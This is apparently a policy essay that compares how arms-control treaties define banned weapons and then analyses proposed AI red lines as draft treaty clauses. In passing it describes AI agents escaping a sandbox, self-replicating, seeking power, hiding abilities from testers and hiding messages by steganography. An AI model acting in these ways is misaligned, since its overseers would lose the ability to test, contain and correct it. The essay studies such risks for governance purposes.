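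The list stayed the same even after a former Soviet weapons chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, published the structures in a book. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter. Both survived, but some months later a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

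In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. They defined each family by a common core with four variable parts, so that slightly altering a molecule would not take it off the list. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, estimates that this covers about 300 billion possible molecules, and more if ring-shaped parts are counted. Two of the parts can each take 880 forms. The other two attach to the same atom, so swapping them makes no difference, and together they give 386,760 distinct pairs. The total is therefore 880 × 880 × 386,760.

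Russia objected that some of those molecules might be only mildly toxic. Its own proposal allowed much smaller variable parts, so the two families covered just seven molecules. It also added other groups, including some chemicals that the US Army had studied as weapons in the Cold War. Russia's narrow version is precise, but a competent chemist could probably get round it. The broad version is harder to evade but includes molecules that nobody has made or tested.

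The sponsors of the broad proposal also had to give an example from each family. Kelle notes that the molecules they chose had never appeared in the open literature on Novichoks. The sponsors probably wanted to avoid publishing the structure of a working weapon. Would-be weapon makers can use any public list of dangerous things to learn what to look for.

### Who can change a definition

The CWC's lists of chemicals (schedules) are much easier to change than its main articles. An amendment to the main articles fails if a single member votes against it at the amendment conference, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. For a change to the schedules, the head of the OPCW evaluates the proposal and the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, makes a recommendation, which takes effect if no member objects within 90 days. If a member does object, the full conference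 of members decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.

The OPCW's Council backed the Western proposal on Novichok agents in January 2019 and declined to back the Russian one in February. According to CBW Events (2019), a reporting service on chemical and biological weapons, Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, both on 9 April, which sent both proposals to the full conference. Russia later dropped a group of chemicals that the OPCW's technical staff had found did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

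On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* quotes the OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, calling this the first update to the annex "in its history". He told members that the changes would bind all of them 180 days after formal notice. No state had to ratify them. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) says the changes take effect on 7 June 2020, about 27 months after the attack in Salisbury.

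Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the new entries did not require members to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists first developed Novichoks. If Russia finished before June 2020, it would never have to declare the site under the new rules.

Costanzi and Koblentz also warned in April 2020 that the update would leave out one of the families Mirzayanov had described. In August 2020, less than eleven weeks after the update took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was not on any schedule but combined features of two of the new entries, a combination that matches the missing family. The poisoning was still illegal under the general purpose criterion, but no state had been required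 to declare any work on the agent.

Kelle concluded that no list can be complete and recommended that members reaffirm the general purpose criterion at their review conference in May 2023. The conference ended without an agreed final document.

The BWC has the opposite problem, since it has no list to update. Its members meet roughly every five years and can record a shared understanding of what its terms cover, such as that they include synthetic organisms. Giordano proposes keeping the general ban and adding an annex that members revise on a regular schedule. The annex would describe agents as well as suspicious kinds and scales of activity. The CWC similarly combines a general ban with lists. The annex would be useful to laboratories and regulators, but the Novichok case suggests that each revision could take years if a powerful member had something to protect.

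### Banning an event

The nuclear test-ban treaty (CTBT) bans an act rather than a material or a device. Each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion".

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The second half of that phrase extends the ban to explosions described as peaceful. In the 1960s and 1970s, American and Soviet engineers tried using nuclear explosives to dig canals and release natural gas. India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion. An exemption for peaceful explosions would have let states go on testing bombs, because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. China asked for such an exemption during the CTBT talks and dropped the request in 1996.

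The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not define "nuclear explosion". The omission was deliberate, at least on the American side. The Clinton administration told the Senate in 1997 that its negotiators had thought a technical definition unnecessary and probably troublesome. With any numerical limit, weapon designers would have been tempted to work just below it, and agreeing on one would have meant discussing how bombs work with states that did not have them.

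A ban on nuclear tests is hard to define at the lowest yields. In a hydronuclear experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to squeeze a small amount of plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction just begins. The chain reaction may release less energy than the chemical explosives. The United States ran about three dozen of these experiments in 1960 and 1961, during a voluntary pause in testing, and considered them consistent with the pause. Early in the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), it wanted to keep the right to conduct experiments with yields of up to about four pounds of TNT equivalent. France and Russia wanted higher limits.

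In August 1995 France and the United States backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and the other nuclear powers followed. Under this zero-yield reading, an experiment breaks the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty if it produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Subcritical experiments, which do not produce one, remain legal, and the United States and Russia both conduct them.

Because the standard rests on statements outside the treaty, critics have doubted that every country shares it. When the US Senate rejected the CTBT in October 1999, some opponents argued that Russia might consider very small tests legal. Most of the evidence suggests otherwise. In 2000, the Russian government told parliament, which was considering ratification, that hydronuclear tests would contradict the treaty.

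Whether Russia has kept to that reading is a separate dispute. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing its testing moratorium in line with the zero-yield standard. Russia denied it, and the United States published no evidence that outsiders could check. Seismic stations easily detect a test of several kilotons, such as North Korea's larger ones, but they may record nothing useful from an underground experiment in a steel vessel with an explosive yield equal to a few pounds of TNT. A limit of, say, one kiloton would have been easier to police, but it would have made many useful weapons tests legal.

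### Banning a design

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, part of a UN convention on conventional weapons, prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether blinding is their only combat function or one of several. It also prohibits states from transferring these weapons to anyone, but does not forbid developing or producing them.

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans only laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, because modern armies constantly use other lasers that might damage an eye, such as those that measure distances and guide bombs. No major army would have given these up, so the protocol expressly excludes blinding that happens as a side effect of lawful use, including attacks on optical equipment. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of sight that leaves vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes,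 which any optician can test.

Eye injuries from a laser are easy to measure, but it is harder to prove that the weapon was designed to blind. A dazzler, a laser meant to overwhelm the eyes temporarily, can cause lasting damage if the target is too close or the beam too strong. A prosecutor would then need specifications, test reports or marketing material to show that the makers meant it to blind. A manufacturer that knew the rule could describe its product as a dazzler or as a weapon against sensors.

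Nevertheless, the laser ban has held. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of past attempts to restrict weapons, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) judge that it has worked "remarkably well to date". They argue that simple prohibitions with an obvious focal point work best because each side knows what to expect from the other. They also find that states give up weapons more readily when those weapons offer little military advantage. Armies had other ways to disable soldiers, so the ban may owe its success as much to weak demand as to its wording.

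### Banning a range

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. The ban covered ballistic and cruise missiles, whatever warhead they carried, so inspectors did not have to determine whether a missile was nuclear or what its owner planned to do with it. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

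Range suited both governments because each could track the other's flight tests with radar and satellites. But a missile's range depends on its fuel, payload and flight path, so the treaty had to specify how to measure it. A new ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance its owner had tested it to. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could cover in its standard design mode before running out of fuel.

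A state could exploit either rule. Russia tested a new ballistic missile, the RS-26, once to slightly more than 5,500 km and then to much shorter distances. The long flight put the missile outside the INF Treaty, although it looked well suited to targets within the banned range. Most American officials accepted that this was legal.

A dispute over a cruise missile, the 9M729, ended the treaty. The treaty let a state test sea- and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. According to American intelligence, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to distances under 500 km. From the two sets of tests, the United States concluded that Russia had built a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited range. Russia said that the missile could fly only 480 km. It displayed one to foreign military officers in January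 2019, but they could not tell its range from its exterior.

The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019. Later that month it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 km, which the treaty would have prohibited. The treaty's numerical range limit had made the obligation very clear, but the parties could still dispute facts that only one side could fully see.

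### Permitted purposes

Every definition has to leave room for legitimate activity, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does by listing permitted purposes. States may use toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research and medicine, for protection against chemical weapons, for military purposes that do not depend on the chemicals' toxicity, and for law enforcement, including riot control. The military exemption covers rocket fuel, for example, which can be highly poisonous but is used for propulsion.

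Law enforcement is the permitted purpose that has caused the most trouble. The convention lets police use tear gas at home but forbids armies to use it "as a method of warfare". Some officials inferred that tear gas was not a chemical weapon. *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, a statement to the US Congress by Chayes, Meselson and Smith, argues that the text rules this out. Every riot control agent also meets the definition of a toxic chemical, so the general purpose criterion applies to it. On that reading, tear gas is legal only when it is intended for a permitted purpose.

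The same exemption came into question in October 2002, when Russian forces pumped a much more dangerous chemical, an aerosol based on the powerful opioid fentanyl, into a Moscow theatre where armed militants were holding hostages. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Since ending a siege is a police task, Russia could argue that the convention allowed the gas. Nineteen years later, in December 2021, the convention's members voted that "law enforcement" does not include spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

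Exemptions can also be too narrow. Saxitoxin, a poison that builds up in shellfish, is on Schedule 1, and food safety laboratories need tiny amounts of it to test seafood. The original rules required 30 days' notice before any transfer between countries. Members later added a paragraph that lets states send up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic use and give notice at the time of transfer. It is easy to check whether a transfer qualifies, because the exemption names a chemical and an amount.

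The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. Its members could allow peaceful ones only if a review conference agreed by consensus and the treaty was then amended. This is the strictest arrangement, and it is workable because hardly anyone needs a nuclear explosion for a peaceful purpose. Chemicals and microbes have too many ordinary uses for drafters to ban them outright.

### What each technique makes easy and hard to prove

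| Technique | Example | Easier to prove | Harder to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose criterion | BWC Article I, CWC Article II | That the ban covers a new agent; that a huge stockpile has no peaceful use | The purpose of a small stock, or of a plant that could make vaccines or weapons |
| Schedule with quantities | CWC Schedules 1 to 3 | That a sample contains a listed chemical, or that a site has exceeded its limit | That a state is hiding an unlisted agent |
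| Banned event | CTBT | That a large explosion took place | That a tiny one did, or that none did |
| Design feature | Blinding laser protocol | That a victim's injury meets the definition of blindness | That the makers intended the weapon to blind |
| Physical measurement | INF Treaty | That a missile flew a prohibited distance in an observed test | How far a missile could fly if its owner tests it only over short distances |

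## Reading the AI red lines as treaty clauses

The Beijing signatories stated their five red lines in fewer than 120 words. To turn them into treaty clauses, drafters would have to decide who must obey each line, what it prohibits, what threshold applies, and which exceptions to allow. The table breaks down the wording that IDAIS published.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | Words of degree | Stated exception |
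|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | "Be able to copy or improve itself", which includes creating new systems | "Similar or greater abilities", for new systems | "Explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Power seeking | "Take actions" to increase its power and influence | "Unduly" | None |
| Weapons assistance | Make "actors" better able to "design" weapons of mass destruction, or itself "violate" the BWC or CWC | "Substantially increase" | None |
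| Cyberattacks | "Be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" | "Serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | None |
| Deception | Be able to make its designers or regulators misjudge whether it could or would cross the other lines | "Consistently" | None |

The table has no column for who must obey because the entry would be the same for all five red lines, which each begin with "No AI system" or "No AI systems".

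### Who has to obey

Taken literally, that wording puts the duty on software. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, treats AI systems as objects that cannot bear legal responsibility, however independently they act. A court cannot fine a model as it would a company, or jail it as it would a person.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) partly defends the wording. It calls AI agents "de facto" subjects of law because an agent that acts in the world will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever its legal status. This idea is useful to a developer, who can train a model not to copy itself and then check whether it obeys, but it doesn't help an enforcer decide whom to pursue when the model disobeys.

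The signatories must therefore have had people in mind, and the rest of their statement suggests they meant developers. They put the onus on developers to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that systems will not cross the lines. The organisers' summary on *International Dialogues on AI Safety* describes the list as a call for "prohibiting development of AI systems that can" do the things it names. Six months later, the same series of meetings produced a statement in Venice, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Under it, developers of the most advanced AI must demonstrate to domestic authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross lines such as the Beijing ones.

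A company breaks a ban on development if it trains a model that turns out to be able to replicate, even if nobody could have predicted it. It breaks a duty to demonstrate safety if it goes ahead without good evidence, even if the model is harmless. The duty is easier to enforce because a regulator can see that evidence is missing without proving what the model can do.

### Replication and improvement

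The words "able to" make this a line about capability, but whether a model can copy itself depends partly on its surroundings. It needs access to its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), a second computer to run on and a way to reach that computer. The same model might succeed from an ordinary office network but fail from a locked-down data centre. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, so such a model needs only enough skill to fetch a file and start it. The Beijing line does not specify which surroundings to assume.

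Approval is a permission, and a system that lacks permission may still be able to act, just as a burglar can enter a house without the owner's consent. The exception's wording therefore works only if something technical stops the system when approval is missing, such as a digital key that only a person holds.

The line also requires "assistance". Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to install itself on three new servers but doesn't help it do so. The engineer has explicitly approved the copying, but the agent has shown that it can copy itself without assistance, so a literal reading of the line would prohibit the agent. The signatories probably wanted a person to remain a necessary part of the process. That aim is reasonable, but a treaty would have to state what the person must do.

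One commenter under the campaign's launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, objected that a line of this kind might ban evolutionary algorithms, a long-established technique in which a program makes many varied copies of candidate solutions and keeps the best. Another replied that copying inside a contained program is nothing like releasing a virus that spreads across the internet. The reply is sensible, but the Beijing wording does not distinguish contained copying from copying that spreads.

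Improvement is harder to define than copying. The line includes creating new systems of similar or greater abilities, so it covers AI research done by AI systems. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found its participants divided on whether red lines for such research would work. One difficulty is that even routine tools for making code run faster could count as self-improvement. Another is that, as one participant put it, "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it.

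A proposal from December 2025 illustrates the trade-off. That month The Future Society, one of the organisations behind the Global Call, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries to discuss red lines at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference held that year in London. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants discussed an outright ban on systems that update their own weights in real time, including through "online learning". Such a ban is concrete enough to test, but it would cover a spam filter that learns from each new message and miss a company whose AI agents design and train a separate, more capable model.

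### Power seeking

This line concerns behaviour, since a system crosses it only by acting. The word "unduly" makes the line hard to apply because it implies that some increases in power are acceptable but gives no way to tell which. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* asks whether a persuasive answer to a user's question or an attempt to get more computing power for a harmless task would count as undue.

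The post's suggested replacement is an action that gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This is an improvement, because nobody has to judge whether the increase was proper. But it would also prohibit an agent from installing powerful software at its user's request. An exception for authorised actions would allow this, but a company could then also authorise its system to take over the company's budget.

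The post also suggests listing special cases, and participants in Athens discussed two that would fit. One would bar advanced models from direct access to the hardware that hosts them, and the other would bar them from dealing with large financial or cloud computing services. An inspector could check for an account or a password far more easily than for undue influence. The participants doubted that the restrictions would hold, because a capable model might find a back door or persuade a person to act for it. The restrictions would also outlaw useful products, such as an agent that rents servers for a software team.

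### Weapons assistance

The biological and chemical weapons conventions bind states, so an AI system cannot violate them, and strictly speaking a terrorist cannot either. Someone who makes ricin in a garage breaks national criminal law, which the conventions oblige states to enact.

The most natural reading is that the signatories meant, in shorthand, that no AI system should help anyone do what the conventions forbid states to do. On this reading, the conventions define what counts as a weapon, and the system's developer bears the duty.

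States may already have a related duty of their own. A government that let a company sell step-by-step help with biological weapons would arguably breach its duty under Article IV of the BWC to prevent such work on its territory. The BWC's ban on assistance, in Article III, covers only help given to states, groups of states and international organisations. The CWC's ban is broader and forbids states to assist "anyone" in activities that it prohibits. If a government laboratory ran a model that helped a terrorist group make sarin, other parties could argue that the government had assisted the group.

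Several Athens participants wanted to build on these duties by having courts apply the BWC, the CWC and the NPT to AI. They preferred this to a new treaty, which might turn out weaker. Nearly every state has already accepted the existing rules, but the approach lacks a court to apply them. The BWC does not provide for one, and the CWC sends disputes to the ICJ only if both sides agree. The UN General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which would carry authority but would not be binding.

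Nearly every word in the other half of the Beijing line is a problem. The signatories did not say what "substantially increase" is measured against. A model might add little to what a beginner could do with a search engine, but a great deal to what the same beginner could do alone. Specialists call this increase in a person's success "uplift". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds the same fault with the phrase "meaningful uplift", which identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

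"Design" is too narrow, because someone who follows a known recipe for a nerve agent has designed nothing. "Actors" is probably too broad, because it includes the official weapons laboratories of the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. Read literally, the clause would prohibit those laboratories from using AI to design a warhead, and the five governments are unlikely to accept that restriction unintentionally.

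Other versions of the line avoid some of these problems but create others. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and eight co-contributors propose that AI must not facilitate the development of such weapons "by malicious actors". This wording exempts official laboratories, at least in their own governments' view, but requires an AI system to identify who is malicious. *AI red lines* argues that a good red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross and the same everywhere. It concedes that the weapons line is hard to define clearly, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge.

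UN Secretary-General António Guterres used stricter wording. According to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, director of the French Center for AI Safety, Guterres told the Security Council that AI must never lower "the barriers to acquiring or deploying prohibited weapons". This wording sets no threshold for how much the barriers must be lowered, so it would cover translation software that helps someone read a foreign chemistry manual.

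One red line discussed in Athens would stop models from producing formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that someone "could" use to make a weapon. This would cover the formula for chlorine, which has been used as a weapon. The proposal omits the test of purpose that both conventions rely on, so it would block much ordinary chemistry.

### Cyberattacks and deception

The cyberattack line defines a capability by the damage it causes, and damage depends on the victim as well as the attacker. The same program might shut down a hospital with outdated computers but fail against a bank. A tester would have to choose the target, and that choice could decide the result. It is also unclear whether an AI acts "autonomously" if a person picks the victim and types a single instruction. The line has no exception for security testing, in which companies pay specialists to attack their own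 systems, and an AI tool that is good at this work could also attack anyone else.

Scientists who met in London in April 2026 warned in a statement that some advanced systems can already carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). That comes close to describing a red line that systems have crossed. The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay, but they did not ask for a ban on those systems. They wanted "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", with early access for people who defend computer networks.

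This is closer to a licensing scheme than to a prohibition, which suits a capability that defenders need too. It is also better drafted than the Beijing line because it names the parties who must act, and a footnote defines "non-state actors" as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI.

The deception line refers to the other four, so anything unclear in them is also unclear in it. "Consistently" sets a lenient standard, because a system that misleads its developer once, just before release, may already have done the harm. The line also does not require intent to deceive, so a model whose abilities surprise everyone because the tests were poor might seem to have crossed it.

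Evidence is an even bigger obstacle. If a system hides its abilities well, its testers will honestly report that it is safe, so an enforcer would mostly catch systems that hide their abilities poorly. The Beijing line also makes no exception for safety researchers, who sometimes train a model to deceive to learn how to detect deception. The BWC permits protective work for similar reasons.

Athens participants discussed a related ban on deploying any model that shows a capability for steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary text. A model that can write a poem in which the first letters of the lines spell a name has a simple form of that capability.

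### How the Global Call changes the wording

*Global Call for AI Red Lines* mostly avoids making an AI system the subject of its examples. They begin with "prohibiting" and then name an act, which is closer to treaty language, but the act differs from one example to the next.

| Act to prohibit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Delegating | Nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions |
| Using | Social scoring and mass surveillance; generating sexual images of children |
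| Using or deploying | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control; systems that pass as human without disclosing that they are AI |
| Deploying | Systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction; superhuman persuasion of large populations |
| "Uncontrolled release" | Cyberattack agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Developing | Systems that nobody can immediately shut down after losing control of them |
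| Developing or deploying | Systems able to replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization |

Some of this variation makes sense, since different dangers arise at different stages. But the weapons example would let a company build a model that gives expert help with nerve agents, as long as the company did not deploy it. A secret weapons programme would have no reason to offer its model to the public, so the line would restrain the programme only if "deployment" included internal use, and the organisers do not say whether it does. They also kept the phrase about AI systems that violate the weapons conventions.

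The replication example has the opposite problem. If development is the offence, a company commits it as soon as training gives a model the ability to replicate, perhaps weeks before any test reveals that ability. The BWC bans development too, but a state that develops a biological weapon generally knows it is doing so. A fair ban on developing this capability would have to depend on what the developer knew or should have tested for.

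The organisers attribute their replication example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but their version requires only human authorization, not "assistance", so a system could replicate without human help once someone had authorized it. They also added "significantly" before "improving", which permits small improvements without defining how small.

The minimum contents listed in the cyberattack example include the discovery and use of unknown software flaws at a pace that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". This compares the model with the people who repair software, so a legal model could become illegal just because those people slowed down. The persuasion example joins two conditions with "and": the system must exceed human experts, and someone must be using it to manipulate large populations. An enforcer would therefore have to wait for the manipulation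 to begin.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that countries with prohibitions on general-purpose AI mostly restrict how people use it. The international debate, however, is largely about what systems can do, and includes proposals to make developers prove before release that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The survey concludes that negotiators would struggle to find national rules to draw on in the areas with the gravest potential harm.

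### What the Athens participants disputed

The Athens discussions were private, and remarks could not be attributed to anyone. The Future Society cautions that the red lines it lists "do not represent full consensus among participants". It campaigns for red lines and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties, so its record of the objections deserves some trust.

Participants in Athens complained that any threshold for self-improvement would be arbitrary, because AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems and there is no natural point at which to draw a line. But treaties contain many arbitrary numbers. A plant that makes 199 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical is hardly safer than one that makes 201. Such a number works if the parties can measure what it limits and would rather have some limit than none. The objection is therefore strongest as a point about measurement,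 because self-improvement has no agreed unit like the tonne. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* quotes a former researcher at a leading AI company who called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another participant worried that a line drawn too early would hold back useful work.

On national security, participants expected governments and companies to argue that superficial human oversight was enough to satisfy a red line because winning the AI race was in everyone's interest. They noted a similar problem with autonomous weapons, where an outsider can rarely tell whether an officer has reviewed a machine's recommendation or just clicked "approve". The phrase "explicit human approval" in the Beijing line is open to the same abuse. The Beijing list neither grants nor rules out an exemption for national security, but the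 Council of Europe's convention, which excludes national defence, suggests that governments would favour one.

Participants disagreed about what makes manipulation "material" and how to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm. Several argued that if regulators accepted the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" before acting, they might never deal with harms that build up slowly and differ from person to person. This is a fair warning against requiring every red line to be measurable. It applies less to replication and weapons assistance, where testers can at least set a task and see whether someone completes it.

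### Two illustrative clauses

Campaigners have written prohibitions in treaty form. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that quotes the blinding laser protocol for comparison, opens with two duties. Each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence, and each "prohibits and prevents" its development within its borders. The first duty restrains governments, and the second requires them to stop private companies.

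The two clauses below use the same structure. They are illustrations only, and no government or organisation has proposed them.

> **Autonomous replication**
>
> (1) Each State Party undertakes never to operate or release an AI system that can replicate autonomously, and shall prohibit and prevent anyone on its territory or under its control from doing so. (2) An AI system replicates autonomously if it starts a working copy of itself, altered or not, on a computer without the approval of the person entitled to control that computer. A stored backup is not a working copy. (3) Approval is valid only if a named person gives it in advance, for a stated number of copies and a stated period. (4) A State Party may license tests of autonomous replication at a declared facility that has no outside network connection. (5) The Annex sets the test tasks and the success rate at which a system counts as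 able to replicate. Testers shall examine each system with the access and safeguards it will have in use. The Parties shall review the Annex every year.

Paragraph 5 defines "able to". A model that could copy itself only by escaping a well-guarded data centre might pass, but the same model might fail if its developer planned to publish its weights. The clause could therefore stop developers from publishing the weights of the most capable models. Some governments would oppose it for that reason, and they should be able to see this effect from the text.

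Paragraph 3 leaves a record of who approved what, which makes careless approval easier to punish, though it does not guarantee that the named person pays attention. The clause binds the state's own agencies and contains no exemption for national security, so a government that wanted one would have to ask for it openly.

The clause covers improvement only in the form of altered copies, so a company could still let AI agents carry out the research for its next model. This is a serious gap, as many of the Beijing signatories would say, but nobody has yet defined improvement well enough to ban it without banning ordinary software work.

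> **Assistance with biological and chemical weapons.** Each State Party undertakes never to provide anyone with an AI system that gives substantial assistance in developing, producing, acquiring or using a biological or chemical weapon, and shall prohibit and prevent any person on its territory or under its control from doing so. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention determine what counts as such a weapon. Assistance is substantial if people who use the system complete the tasks in the Annex more often than people with similar training who do not use it, by at least the margin stated there. The Annex also sets the comparison groups, and the Parties shall keep the details of the tasks confidential. Testers shall examine the system as its users will receive it, try to defeat its safeguards, and remove any safeguard that users could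 remove. A provider may give fuller assistance for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes to users whose identity, institution and project it has verified.

This clause tests what the system provides to people in general, so it applies whether or not a user is malicious. A model with the knowledge to make a weapon would be legal if it reliably refused to help, even under a determined attempt to get around its refusals. The exception for verified users follows the London signatories, who wanted to limit the most dangerous biological capabilities to people such as researchers at vetted institutions. Keeping the tasks confidential reduces the risk of publishing a guide for weapon makers, a concern that also arose in the Novichok negotiations.

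The clause omits nuclear weapons because the five states that the NPT allows to keep them would demand an exemption for their own laboratories. A separate clause would be easier to negotiate.

| Choice | Beijing statement | Global Call | Illustrative clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | AI systems, and by implication developers | Not stated | States, and through them people and companies |
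| Human role in replication | Approval and assistance | Authorization | Advance approval by a named person |
| Self-improvement | Prohibited without approval and assistance | Prohibited without authorization if significant | Left out, except for altered copies |
| Degree of weapons assistance | "Substantially increase" | "Facilitate" | A margin over a comparison group |
| Nuclear weapons | Included | Included | Left out |
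| Exceptions for research | None | None | Licensed tests and verified users |

### Whether scientists should do the drafting

Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* criticised the Global Call for leaving the hard part, the details, to governments. The organisers answer that definitions have to come from "scientific-diplomatic dialogues", and that their job was to start those dialogues.

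This reply has considerable merit. Scientists do not know which inspections a defence ministry would tolerate, and a detailed text gives every potential signatory something to object to. When a commenter under the launch post regretted that the Call did not mention human extinction, one of the organisers replied that focusing on it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. Another commenter argued that leaving the lines open respects the negotiators, who get to decide where the limits go. Even finished treaties leave terms undefined, as the CTBT does with "nuclear explosion".

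The reply works well for everything in the two annexes, because a statement by scientists doesn't need to fix a success rate or a comparison group. It works less well for who must obey and which act is forbidden. Those are the political substance of a prohibition, and a government cannot know what it is supporting without them. In the 1990s the International Campaign to Ban Landmines called for a ban on the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Diplomats wrote the definitions later, but governments already knew what the campaigners wanted them to give up.

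The Beijing signatories could have been as direct as a treaty without writing one. They could have written, "Every state should forbid companies to release a system that can copy itself to other people's computers." That sentence is about half as long as their line on replication, and negotiators could use it as a starting point.

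## Setting a limit that can be measured

Even a direct rule needs a number, such as the tonnages in the Chemical Weapons Convention, before anyone can enforce it. For AI, the number could apply to a capability, a behaviour or an input such as training compute.

A limit on capability relies on evaluations, which give firm evidence only when the model succeeds. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because it had poor tools or too little time, or because it recognised the test and held back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

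A limit on behaviour relies on records of what systems have done. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Nobody had to design a test for this because the escape itself was the evidence, but the drawback is that such evidence arrives only after an escape has happened.

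A clean test record also doesn't show that a model will never cross the limit. If testers watch a model through a million independent tasks and never see it copy itself without permission, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in a million. A model that handles ten million tasks a day could still copy itself about thirty times a day.

Compute is easier to count than either, and a regulator can count it before anyone knows what the model can do. Like the tonnage thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a compute threshold measures an ingredient, and regulators have to infer the harm from it. The threshold becomes unreliable when developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of compute.

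### Company thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

AI developers have had to be more specific than the Beijing signatories about how much help with a weapon is too much, because their safety frameworks need a point at which stronger safeguards apply. The table paraphrases the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025).

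| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Replaces scarce specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a novel weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
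| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |

At all three companies, a model that crosses the lower threshold needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous conversations, but the company can go on selling it. In this respect the thresholds work like the CWC's figures for Schedule 2 chemicals, which make a factory subject to inspection without making its product illegal.

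The companies' adverbs are no more precise than the one in the Beijing statement. Anthropic admits that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The frameworks are more precise about what to compare a model with. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with that of the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold is set relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

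A fixed baseline year matters because a moving baseline can hide a large change. If each of ten successive models raised a novice's chances by a quarter over the one before, the last would raise them more than ninefold, though no single release looked alarming. But comparing against a fixed year gets harder over time. Researchers in 2026 cannot give a control group the internet of 2021, before search engines began answering questions with AI.

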